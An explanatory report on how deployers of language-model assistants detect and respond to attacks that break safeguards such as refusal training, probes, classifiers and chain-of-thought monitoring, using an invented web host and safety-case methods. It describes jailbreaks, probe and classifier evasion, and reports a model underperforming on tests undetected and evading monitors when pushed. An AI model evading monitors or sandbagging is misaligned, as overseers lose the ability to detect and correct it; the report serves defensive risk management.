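# How deployers learn that attacks have broken an AI safety technique, and what they do next

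## What safety techniques assume and how an attack breaks an assumption

AI safety techniques are methods for stopping an AI system from causing harm or helping people cause it. Many protect large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment (a "token"). A safeguard is any measure in a deployed system meant to prevent or detect harmful use or behaviour.

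The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research for policymakers, lists seventeen kinds of technical safeguard and gives a limitation for each. Each safeguard works only if certain assumptions about the model, its users and its traffic are true. An attack that proves one of these assumptions false does more damage than one that only gets past the safeguard, because it removes the reason to trust the safeguard in untested cases.

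### Who controls which safeguard

The developer trains the model and usually controls the safeguards built into it. The deployer puts a system into use, often one built on another company's model. A company that serves its own model is both developer and deployer. Finders discover ways past the safeguards, and evaluators test the safeguards systematically. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, do this by posing as attackers, in partnership with developers (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case that involved all these roles. Researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic both develops and serves. Anthropic trained a new classifier in response, and a US government centre tested both the old and the new safeguards.

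Deployers often control little of what they depend on. For example, Tarnwick, an invented web-hosting company, has a support assistant that answers billing questions and repairs customers' website code. Tarnwick rents the underlying model from a developer, which has trained it to refuse harmful requests and runs a probe and a safety classifier on the traffic. Tarnwick can't change any of these, and it notices them only when a customer gets a refusal or a blocked reply. It has added its own filter, a small classifier that its engineers trained on old support tickets, and it keeps logs. Above all, Tarnwick wants to stop the assistant from helping anyone break into someone else's website. This is difficult because honest customers have good reason to ask how someone might break into their own sites.

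### Refusal training

Users can coax a language model that has had only its initial training into explaining how to make dangerous substances. Refusal training is meant to prevent this. According to a lay account in The Indian Express in May 2026, the developer assembles thousands of requests that the model should decline, then uses reinforcement learning to make refusals more likely and compliant answers less likely. This training makes changes throughout the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. It doesn't produce a list of forbidden topics that Tarnwick, or even the developer, could inspect and extend.

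Thousands of examples cannot cover everything people might ask. The developer therefore assumes that a model that refuses the training examples will also refuse the same requests in unfamiliar phrasings. Some evidence suggests that models generalise partly from the wrong features. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes an experiment that removed the harmful wording from harmful training requests and kept the innocent remainder, such as a plea for help. Llama models with refusal training refused many of these harmless remnants, but did so less often the further the remnants were reworded from the originals. The experiment measured needless refusals on older open models and did not test attacks. But if a refusal depends on resemblance to the training examples, a harmful request that does not resemble them is more likely to get through. Refusals can also fail to generalise when nobody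 is attacking the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have found chatbots more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. Developers respond with adversarial training, in which they construct attacks and train the model to handle them properly. But they need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so people tend to find new jailbreaks before developers have trained the model to handle them.

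### Activation probes

An activation probe is a small classifier that works on numbers inside the model. For every token, the model computes a long list of numbers at each of its layers, its activations. To build a probe, engineers run labelled prompts through the model, some harmful and some benign, store the activations from one layer, and fit a classifier that separates the two groups. The simplest design, one of the baselines that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out to improve, multiplies the activations *x* of each token by a learned set of weights *w* and averages the result over the *n* tokens of the prompt:

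score = (1/*n*) × (*w·x*₁ + *w·x*₂ + … + *w·x*ₙ)

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the operator can block the request or send it to a slower check. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation.

The probe's builders assume that the signal they found in the training prompts will also appear in other prompts, and that it will persist when someone tries to suppress it. Ordinary variation in prompts can break the first assumption. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They found that the averaging design missed 99% of harmful requests in very long inputs, because averaging dilutes the few relevant tokens. A design that scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score missed about 3%.

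Deliberate suppression is harder to judge. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* (2026) argues that attackers can manipulate a model's output far more easily than its internal representations, though this is a developer's claim about its own product. Research has nonetheless shown that probes can fail against attackers who target them. Kramár and colleagues concede that their improvements do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

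Only someone who runs the model can install a probe. Tarnwick receives finished text from the developer's servers and never has the activations.

### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a separate AI system that screens a model's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds one. Staff write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules on which categories of content to allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and which to forbid, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without harmlessness training generates requests and answers for each category. The team translates and paraphrases these and adds known jailbreaks to produce more examples, then trains a classifier on the whole collection. The output classifier updates its score at every token, so the system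 can stop an answer partway through.

Developers generate this varied training data to support one assumption, that harmful traffic will resemble it. A cautious threshold leaves some margin for error. Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets past the threshold may still reach nothing dangerous. As a result, the classifiers also refuse some requests from honest users.

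Anthropic's first generation of classifiers also depended on the less obvious assumption that harm would show in either the question or the answer when each was judged alone. Testers found harmful exchanges in which neither looked harmful by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing the separate classifiers with one that judges the answer in the context of the question. Hired attackers then found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often as before. Training the old classifiers on more examples might have caught some of the earlier attacks, but the output classifier still would not have seen the question.

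Developers also chain safeguards together. In Anthropic's newer system, a probe screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that needs more compute. This keeps the added compute to about 1%. The second stage never runs on an exchange that the probe has scored as harmless, so it can't catch an attack that the probe misses. Chained safeguards can therefore depend on the same assumption, and a deployer who counts them as independent overestimates the protection they provide.

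Tarnwick has more say over classifiers than over any other safeguard. It can screen everything that enters and leaves its assistant, and retrain its own filter whenever it likes. It has less say over the developer's classifier and may not know exactly how it works, since developers have reason to keep the details private. Sharma and colleagues, for example, omit some details of theirs to protect the system.

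### Chain-of-thought monitoring

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An automated monitor reads this text and flags signs of harmful intent, so that the operator can block the action, substitute a safer one or look more closely. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper, gives two reasons why this can work. The first is that models often write down their reasoning even when the task doesn't require it. The second is that they have to write it down on hard enough tasks, because nearly all leading models are transformers, in which results from later layers can return to earlier layers only through the text the model has written. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through that text.

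The monitor is useful only if the reasoning that matters appears in the text and a reader can understand it. Korbak and colleagues call this assumption fragile, and several of their reasons involve no attacker. Much heavier reinforcement learning could push the text away from legible English. Training that rewards short or inoffensive reasoning could make the text a poorer record of how the model reached its answer. New architectures could keep the reasoning entirely in the activations. These are mostly forecasts, supported by a few earlier experiments, but they imply that a routine model update could make the safeguard useless without any attack. Tarnwick would have trouble noticing, because it can read only as much of the chain of thought as the developer chooses to show.

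### A missed case, a narrow bypass and a break

People use the word "broken" for different events. Suppose a Tarnwick customer asks, in plain words, for help hacking into a competitor's website, and the assistant helps. Staff then send the same request another hundred times, and the assistant refuses ninety-nine times. The first response is a missed case, a kind of error that every safeguard makes at some rate and that Tarnwick accepted when it launched the assistant.

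Now suppose a security researcher reports a wording that works nearly every time, but only to get a list of weaknesses in one outdated shopping plug-in. When Tarnwick's staff ask about a different plug-in, or for something else the rules forbid, the model refuses again. The researcher has found a narrow bypass, a jailbreak that unlocks one specific behaviour. It may still be serious if thousands of shops run that plug-in. It shows a gap in the safeguard's coverage, which the developer can probably fill with more training examples.

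A break shows that an assumption behind a safeguard is false under attack. The same researcher returns with thirty unrelated forbidden requests, all reworded by one method, and the assistant answers twenty-six. Tarnwick applies the method to thirty new requests that the researcher has never seen and gets much the same result. The topic evidently makes no difference, so the refusals depended on the phrasing. Tarnwick's own filter also let the answers through, because the old support tickets contained nothing worded like this. Training the assistant on these sixty requests would fix those cases, but Tarnwick still wouldn't know whether it would refuse other requests reworded the same way.

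To tell a narrow bypass from a general failure of refusals, Tarnwick repeated one request, then changed the task while keeping the wording, then applied the attack method to requests of its own choosing. The distinction is not always clear, because a dozen narrow bypasses, each fairly harmless alone, may together be good evidence that refusals do not generalise.

The closest term in the literature to a break is "universal jailbreak", an attack that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The two overlap, but a laboratory result can disprove a probe's assumption without yielding a usable jailbreak. Evaluators also set different thresholds for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues require a strategy to work reliably on the "vast majority" of queries in a domain and to produce highly detailed answers. Cunningham and colleagues cite that definition as "a majority of target queries",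 but their main result is that no attack on the final system got answers to all eight test questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. They count an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it answers more than five of the eight, which is a majority, in at least half the detail. Anthropic reports one such vulnerability in the final system but also states that nobody has found a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute requires only that an attack work across a range of malicious requests for a given model, and by December 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. A deployer who reads "no universal jailbreak" needs to know how many questions an attack had to answer, and in how much detail, to count as one.

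### Why a break differs from a software bug

Some apparent breaks in a safety technique are ordinary software bugs, which companies can handle through their long-standing routines for such bugs. During Anthropic's first bounty programme, one report seemed to show a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an implementation error that let the system deliver up to 128 tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged the output as harmful.

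A language model selects among probable continuations, so a prompt that fails on one try may succeed on the next. This makes a real break hard to define exactly. The finder has to report how often the attack works, and the developer can promise only to block a certain share of attempts. After the Amazon report, Anthropic said that its new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests than before.

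One flaw can also affect many vendors at once. Leading companies build their protections with the same basic techniques, The Indian Express reported, and researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems with a single approach to rephrasing. But systems differ widely in how well they resist attack. The UK AI Security Institute tested two systems released six months apart, and needed ten minutes of expert work to defeat one's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the other's. It attributes such differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences, and it found almost no correlation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. So Tarnwick cannot assume that another vendor's model is free of the flaw, or that a newer, more capable model will fix it.

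An attack may have no complete patch. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is so for one class of attack. In SQL injection, a website's database runs text that an attacker submitted as data as if it were a command. Programmers can prevent this by keeping commands and data strictly apart. In prompt injection, a language model treats text in a document or web page as an instruction. The same defence isn't available because a language model has no inherent boundary between data and instructions. The Record quoted the centre's conclusion that prompt injection "will remain a residual risk", to be managed through careful design and operation. That argument does not automatically apply to refusals and classifiers, but Anthropic similarly thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

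The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The UK AI Security Institute notes that basic techniques can cheaply remove trained refusals, and anyone who runs a copy can switch off the monitors around it. The developer cannot patch or recall copies it does not host. The Centre for Future Generations writes in *Beyond the binary* that such models "cannot be contained" once released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found a general absence of reporting on how well models resist tampering, so a prospective deployer will often find little about it in the documentation. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising, because an attacker has less to unlock in a model that never acquired a dangerous capability, but the UK institute considers it unclear how well this works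 in practice.

If Tarnwick had built its assistant on an open-weights model, it could install its own probe and retrain its copy after an attack broke a safety technique. It would have to do that work itself, and copies that other people already had would still have the flaw.

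## Recording what each safeguard depends on

Nobody at Tarnwick wrote down that its filter works only if harmful answers resemble the old support tickets. The engineers who built the filter probably knew this, but they may have left by the time a colleague reads about a rewording attack on another company's chatbot, and the colleague has no reason to connect the attack with the filter. Developers also leave assumptions unstated. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) notes that their risk models and capability evaluations contain implicit arguments about the safety of the whole system.

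### The assumption register

A deployer can record its assumptions in a register, a table with one row for each safeguard. Each row starts with a claim that a test could contradict, such as "the filter blocks 90% of harmful answers" rather than "the filter keeps customers safe." The next column gives the assumption, which is whatever has to be true for the claim to hold outside the test.

The row also names the attacker the safeguard is meant to stop. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) plan for a "novice", someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. If Tarnwick plans for the same attacker, a team of specialists that defeats the filter after a month hasn't refuted its claim, but Tarnwick should still ask how easily a novice could copy the team's attack.

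Evidence needs a date and a model version, because developers replace models and tests never quite match real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model exposed failures its pre-deployment tests had missed. Tarnwick should also write down what observation would refute the claim, before anyone has a motive to explain that observation away.

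The last two entries are an owner and a fallback, which is what Tarnwick will do on the day the claim fails. The owner must have the authority to start the fallback. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that two employees told top executives they feared the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives ignored them, months before OpenAI's models attacked other organisations.

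Here is how Tarnwick's register might have looked before the researcher's report. The figures in it are invented. The output classifier is Tarnwick's own filter, and the developer runs the other three safeguards.

| Safeguard | Claim | Assumption | Attacker | Evidence and date | What would refute it | Owner | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model answers at most 5% of requests for help attacking someone else's website | It recognises these requests however the customer words them | A customer with no hacking experience and a free weekend | Tarnwick's test, June 2026: 10 of 200 answered | One way of rewording that gets answers on several unrelated topics | Head of support engineering | Switch off code repair, keep billing answers |
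| Activation probe | It flags requests for help with cyberattacks | The signal it learned in training is present in every such request, even when someone tries to suppress it | Unknown; ask the developer | Developer's statement, March 2026; Tarnwick cannot test it | A published attack that keeps a similar probe's scores low, or a notice from the developer | Vendor manager | None; plan as if the probe were absent |
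| Output classifier | It blocks 90% of harmful answers | Harmful answers resemble the old support tickets | A customer with no hacking experience and a free weekend | Tarnwick's test, June 2026: 90 of 100 blocked | A batch of harmful answers that pass, all obtained by one method | Lead engineer for the filter | Staff read every answer containing code before it goes out |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | It catches harmful plans before the assistant edits a customer's code | The reasoning that matters appears in the text, in readable form | Someone who plants instructions in a website's code | Developer's report on the previous model, January 2026 | A harmful edit with nothing suspicious in the reasoning | Vendor manager | A person approves every edit |

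Tarnwick has tested only the safeguards that it can reach by sending the assistant ordinary requests. For the probe and the monitor, it has only the developer's word. Before using a news report to fill in the probe's row, Tarnwick would have to ask whether the monitoring described covers its own traffic. For example, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system in which classifiers inspect a model's activations at every token and pass any concern to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. But the requirement applied to OpenAI's own training runs and evaluations, and to tool use by a model it had not yet released. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing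 cost of whatever it covers, so a vendor has a reason to use it selectively.

The evidence for chain-of-thought monitoring went out of date when the developer changed the model. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. OpenAI has found that monitoring generally gets harder as models become more capable. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI now wants companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. A deployer can copy the idea by marking evidence as expired whenever the model changes.

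### Safety cases

A register lists assumptions one by one but doesn't show how they combine to justify putting the assistant in front of customers. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power show this in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular deployment of a system is safe enough. The writer starts with one broad claim and keeps splitting it until each smaller claim is narrow enough to support with a test or a document.

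The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has been adapting the method to AI. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that developers lacked a way to use a test result to decide about release. For example, they had no way to decide whether a safeguard that took testers nine hours to defeat was strong enough. Clymer and colleagues, who include AISI staff, address this problem with a worked example about an imaginary developer.

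Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that represent the ways someone could cause the harm in question. A red team, which the developer pays to attack its safeguards, then tries to get the model to answer them. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards, and plots how much help each tester has obtained against the hours spent. Banning testers' accounts during the test would make the results erratic, so the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds the time it would have taken to get a new account. A separate team measures how long that takes.

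The developer then feeds these hours into an "uplift model", which needs two more estimates. One is *p*(*t*), the chance that a novice who spends time *t* on an attempt will succeed. The other is *w*(*t*), the share of novices who would spend that long before giving up. In simplified form, the chance that a typical attempt succeeds is

*P* = the sum over all *t* of *w*(*t*) × *p*(*t*)

Safeguards lower *p*(*t*) by taking up a novice's time. A novice who would give up after six weeks and spends four of them on the safeguards has only two left for everything else. The developer calculates the risk with and without the assistant, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds. If this added risk exceeds a threshold fixed beforehand, the developer doesn't release the assistant. After release, the developer keeps testing and must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated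 added risk reaches the threshold.

Much of this depends on surveyed expert opinion, so the final figure is less certain than it looks. Tarnwick lacks the resources for the full exercise but can use the same structure. It should include claims about the model as well as the safeguards, because AISI expects that safety arguments based on safeguards will usually rely in part on what the model can't do. For example, Tarnwick might tolerate an occasional leaked list of weaknesses because the current model can't turn the list into a working attack. A more capable model would invalidate that reasoning even if no one had attacked the safeguards.

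### How an attack removes a step

A defeater is information that casts doubt on part of a safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) separates rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to stop trusting the support for it. If a customer gets a working attack out of the assistant, that rebuts the claim that no customer can. If Tarnwick discovers that its 100 test answers were also in the filter's training data, that undercuts the 90% figure, because the filter may still be that good but the test is no longer grounds for saying so.

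Suppose Tarnwick had launched the assistant on the claim that fewer than 1% of requests for help attacking someone else's website would get a harmful answer past all the safeguards. The argument had four steps:

1. The model answers 5% of such requests.
2. The filter misses 10% of harmful answers.
3. The filter does no worse on the requests that the model fails to refuse.
4. Attackers word their requests much as Tarnwick's testers did.

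The first three steps give 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%, which is well under the limit. The fourth step extends that figure from the test to real attackers.

The researcher's rewording method then got answers to 26 of 30 requests, or 87%, so step 4 no longer holds. The June figures are still correct for plainly worded requests, but they no longer describe what an attacker can do. If the filter had still caught nine answers in ten, about 8.7% of requests would have succeeded. But it caught none of the 26, because it depended on familiar wording just as the refusals did. Step 3 therefore no longer holds either, and the success rate for anyone who knows the method is near 87%.

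The 1% claim no longer holds, so the decisions that depended on it are no longer justified. Tarnwick had let the assistant send out repaired code with no human check because it expected so little harmful material to get through. It had also planned to suspend any customer after three blocked answers, which won't work when the filter blocks nothing. Staff can still switch off code repair within the hour, and the argument never covered the billing answers. Tarnwick can therefore suspend half the service and keep the rest running. It can decide this quickly because it knows which decisions depended on which steps of the argument.

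Clymer and colleagues prepare for this situation better than Tarnwick did. If a jailbreak turned up that their red team had missed, they could no longer claim that testing gives a cautious estimate of how well the safeguards work. But they also separately estimate the most harm that could follow over the next month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, and their argument includes a commitment to correct the deployment within that month. They call the month an arbitrary stand-in for however long a developer needs. Tarnwick never estimated how much damage customers could do before it switched off code repair.

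A defeater's severity depends on what else supports the conclusion. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents an example case with a table that lists each defeater, the claim it targets, whether it is resolved and how severe it is. Many of these defeaters would defeat an argument that rested only on the model's inability to cause harm, but they matter less in the example case because it relies heavily on controls and other safeguards. Before treating a defeater as less serious for this reason, a deployer should check that the same attack can't defeat the other safeguards too.

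Authors can also easily overlook how quickly small doubts add up in a long argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a fragment of a safety case in which seven components all had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 90% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would fall to about 48%. The calculation assumes the components are independent, and several different arguments for the same claim could raise confidence.

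### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

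According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines require someone from another team to write a dissent that looks for holes in the case and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is valid. If a new finding, such as a security vulnerability, might invalidate the case, OpenAI is to start a plan for pausing every affected run immediately. Both this plan and the fallback in each row of Tarnwick's register are there so that nobody has to invent a response after the bad news arrives.

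A customer can't use these guidelines as evidence about the product it buys, because they cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that several layers of protection now reduced its dependence on any single safeguard, including sandboxing.

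The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks that full adoption would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries that the guidelines rely on enumeration. Tarnwick's register has the same weakness, since it can contain only assumptions somebody thought of.

### What to ask a vendor

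Tarnwick can't complete half its register without the developer's help. Published documents will answer some questions, but probably not the ones that matter most to a web host. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, deals with catastrophic and "systemic" risks as Californian and EU law define them, and a customer who breaks into a rival's online shop is nowhere near that scale. Tarnwick should put these questions to its vendor in writing:

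- Which safeguards run on our traffic, with the model version and the plan we pay for? Can you switch any of them off without telling us?
- What kind of attacker did you design each one to stop?
- Which tests did each safeguard pass, on what date and on which version of the model? How long did the testers have, how many attempts did they make, and how many succeeded?
- Did anyone outside the company run tests, and could they publish a bad result?
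- Does any safeguard see only what another has already flagged?
- When a safeguard fails, who tells us, how, and within how many hours? Do you tell us when you suspect a failure, or only once you have confirmed it?
- Will you warn us before you change the model or its safeguards?
- What can we restrict ourselves while you work on a repair?

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, disclosed terms that offer a model for handling publication, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions, so a deployer who reads the report will at least know where the gaps are. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell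 it in discussion unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

A small customer has little leverage, and the vendor may decline to answer some of these questions for fear of helping attackers. If so, Tarnwick should write "unknown" in the evidence column and not rely on the safeguard when deciding what the assistant may do. That fear is a weaker reason to refuse the question about notification, because a vendor can promise a telephone call without revealing how its classifier works.

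### The risk of paperwork

The people who write safety cases usually want to launch the product. Barrett and colleagues describe writing a safety case as a form of motivated reasoning, in which a developer may look for evidence that the system is safe and test it on tasks that are unlikely to show otherwise. They cite a survey in which some experts warned that safety cases could become a "box-checking exercise" without thorough outside evaluation. A deployer could easily rush through a register of what each safeguard depends on, just to satisfy an auditor.

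There is some evidence from a safety-critical industry that writing a safety case can reveal real faults. Barrett and colleagues cite an external review of a missile defence system, which found that the system was at risk of launching a missile inadvertently. A participant attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. This is a single case as a participant remembered it, and the outside reviewers deserve more of the credit than the document does. It supports having a safety case only if somebody hostile will read it.

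Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of criticism, by the team itself, by colleagues who didn't build the safety case, and by outsiders, with revisions after each. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments", and nobody can tell whether an argument is defensible until someone has challenged it. AISI favours detailed safety case sketches, even when the details are guesses, because reviewers can find flaws in them more easily than in high-level arguments.

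Tarnwick can't hire a panel of reviewers, but it can test its register cheaply. Every few months, someone who didn't write the register could pick a newly published attack and ask the owners which rows it threatens and what they would do that day. If the head of support engineering can't find the switch for code repair, Tarnwick learns before an attack that it can't use the fallback it wrote down.

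## Where deployers hear that a safeguard has failed

Tarnwick was lucky that the researcher with the rewording method wrote to it directly. Most people who find a break write to the developer, publish a paper or post on social media, and few of them know which companies rely on the same safeguard. Somebody at Tarnwick therefore has to look for these reports and work out which row of the register each one affects.

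### Research papers

Research is where a deployer is most likely to learn that a whole technique is unsound, whatever product uses it. In October 2026, for example, AISI published an assessment of training-data filtering in open-weight models that work on proteins. AISI found the filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable once someone trains the model further. In February it had announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Neither headline names a product, so an alert for the name of Tarnwick's vendor would miss both.

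A deployer has to work out what such a result means for its own product. A study of protein models doesn't establish that filtering fails the same way in a chatbot, and Tarnwick may not know whether its vendor filters training data at all. Academic experiments also tend to use downloadable models, often old ones, as the study of refusal triggers did with Llama. Researchers commonly withhold the prompts that worked, so a deployer may be unable to repeat the attack on its own product. The result is also rarely new by the time it is published, because the researchers have usually spent weeks or months warning developers and writing the paper.

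Dismissing a paper because it concerns somebody else's model is the worse mistake, since Tarnwick's own safeguards may depend on the same assumption that the attack contradicted.

### System cards

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. It usually comes out on launch day, so a deployer can read it before switching to the model. But the developer chooses the wording, and bad news can be hard to find.

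OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published on 9 July 2026, describes several rounds in which AISI attacked the models' safeguards and OpenAI made repairs in between. In every round AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, including some that kept working through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. AISI often needed only hours to find them, and they didn't appear to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate each reported jailbreak before launch, but AISI expects more testing to turn up similar ones. That expectation matters more to a deployer than the repairs, because it suggests that the jailbreaks reflect a general weakness.

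A busy reader could easily miss AISI's success in every round, which comes near the end of a very long document. It isn't among the six most important things to know that open the card, though these do mention that OpenAI uses outside testers and fixes the jailbreaks they report. The passages just before AISI's result are more reassuring. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best one it found, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark at first and none after repairs. Four private testing organisations also found weaknesses, all of which OpenAI says it mitigated before launch. These statements are compatible with AISI's finding, because the zero applies to a single attack. A deployer who recorded it in a register as the success rate of jailbreaks in general would be badly wrong.

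The card is a public summary of an internal report, and OpenAI left out details that might help attackers. It doesn't include the number of rounds or jailbreaks, or which safeguard failed first, so if Tarnwick rented Sol, it wouldn't know which row of its register to change. It would also have to allow for AISI's unusual access, which Tarnwick's imagined attacker, a customer with a free weekend, doesn't have. The testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and they saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

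The finding also doesn't necessarily apply to other models. Sol and the cheaper Terra have activation classifiers, but Luna, the cheapest of the three, does not. It is unclear from the card whether AISI's jailbreaks also work on the older GPT-5.5, which many customers may still have been using.

Developers also revise these documents, so a deployer who reads a card only at launch will miss later additions. On 3 August OpenAI added tests against an automated attacker to the July card, and it also issued a separate update that month with its own section on safeguards.

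### A developer's warning about its own model

Developers sometimes report a weakness before any outsider does. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published when the model launched on 3 September, discusses the fact that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than Sol's. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledged this decline the same month.

Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to write anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without detection and sometimes got past internal monitors. OpenAI notes that this evidence comes largely from tests in which the model had been told to evade, and that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI has also seen no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

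Tarnwick's register has a row for this assumption, that the reasoning that matters appears as readable text. According to OpenAI, AISI found in July that monitors reading Sol's reasoning were still effective. A customer moving from Sol to Astra would have had to mark that row's evidence as expired after only eight weeks. OpenAI also says the upgrade made the model significantly more robust to jailbreaks, so the evidence for refusal training would have become stronger while the evidence for monitoring became weaker. A customer who recorded only that the new model was "safer" would miss that monitoring had become less reliable.

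People who read the research were warned much earlier. Tomek Korbak and colleagues called the assumption fragile in 2025, and in May 2026 AISI published a report on how oversight of AI systems could degrade. After the Astra launch, Korbak, by then on OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that this kind of monitoring had no good substitute, The Stack reported.

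A deployer can usually believe what a developer admits about a flaw in its own product, because the developer has little to gain by exaggerating it. The greater risk is that the developer leaves something out. The overview gives no figures for the decline, and people who want them may turn to second-hand accounts. Forkast, for example, reported that a monitor reading only Astra's reasoning caught less than 11% of cases when Astra was told to evade oversight. It also attributed the decline to a new architecture that the overview doesn't mention. Tarnwick should check both claims against the full system card before adding either to its register.

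### Government institutes and independent trackers

Deployers have had to rely on OpenAI's wording to learn about AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, because AISI's blog listed no post on that model's safeguards as of 25 November 2026. The jailbreaks would be easier to interpret if AISI had described them itself, since an institute's own account can include details that a developer has less reason to stress. According to The Decoder, AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 and never verified OpenAI's final fix.

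Institutes can also be slow. AISI published its findings on Astra's behaviour in simulated cyberattacks 25 days after the launch, on 28 September. Communication between institutes and developers is still unsettled, and if news reaches a developer late, it will reach the developer's customers even later. In August, AISI told OpenAI about an incident during a routine cyber evaluation, and OpenAI then said it would work on clearer processes for notification and escalation with outside testers.

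Given AISI's earlier record, a deployer could have guessed before reading the card that AISI would break GPT-5.6's safeguards. The deployer learns more from how long the testers took, what access they had and whether they expect similar attacks to work after the repair.

Independent trackers run the same attacks against several companies' models, which helps deployers choose between vendors. Their results depend heavily on the attacks they use. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported no universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol less than three weeks after OpenAI disclosed that AISI had found them in every round of testing. FAR.AI had combined publicly documented techniques, whereas AISI's experts could watch the safeguards at work. Both results can be correct, but a deployer who saw only the tracker would be too confident in the model's safeguards.

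### Vulnerability and incident databases

Software security teams get much of their news from shared databases, so a deployer may expect to find broken AI safeguards there. Four of the best known serve other purposes:

- The CVE programme gives a reference number to each publicly disclosed vulnerability, normally in a particular product. That suits an ordinary bug, such as the implementation error that came to light in Anthropic's first bounty programme. It doesn't suit the discovery that refusals depend on phrasing, which has no affected version and no fixed one.
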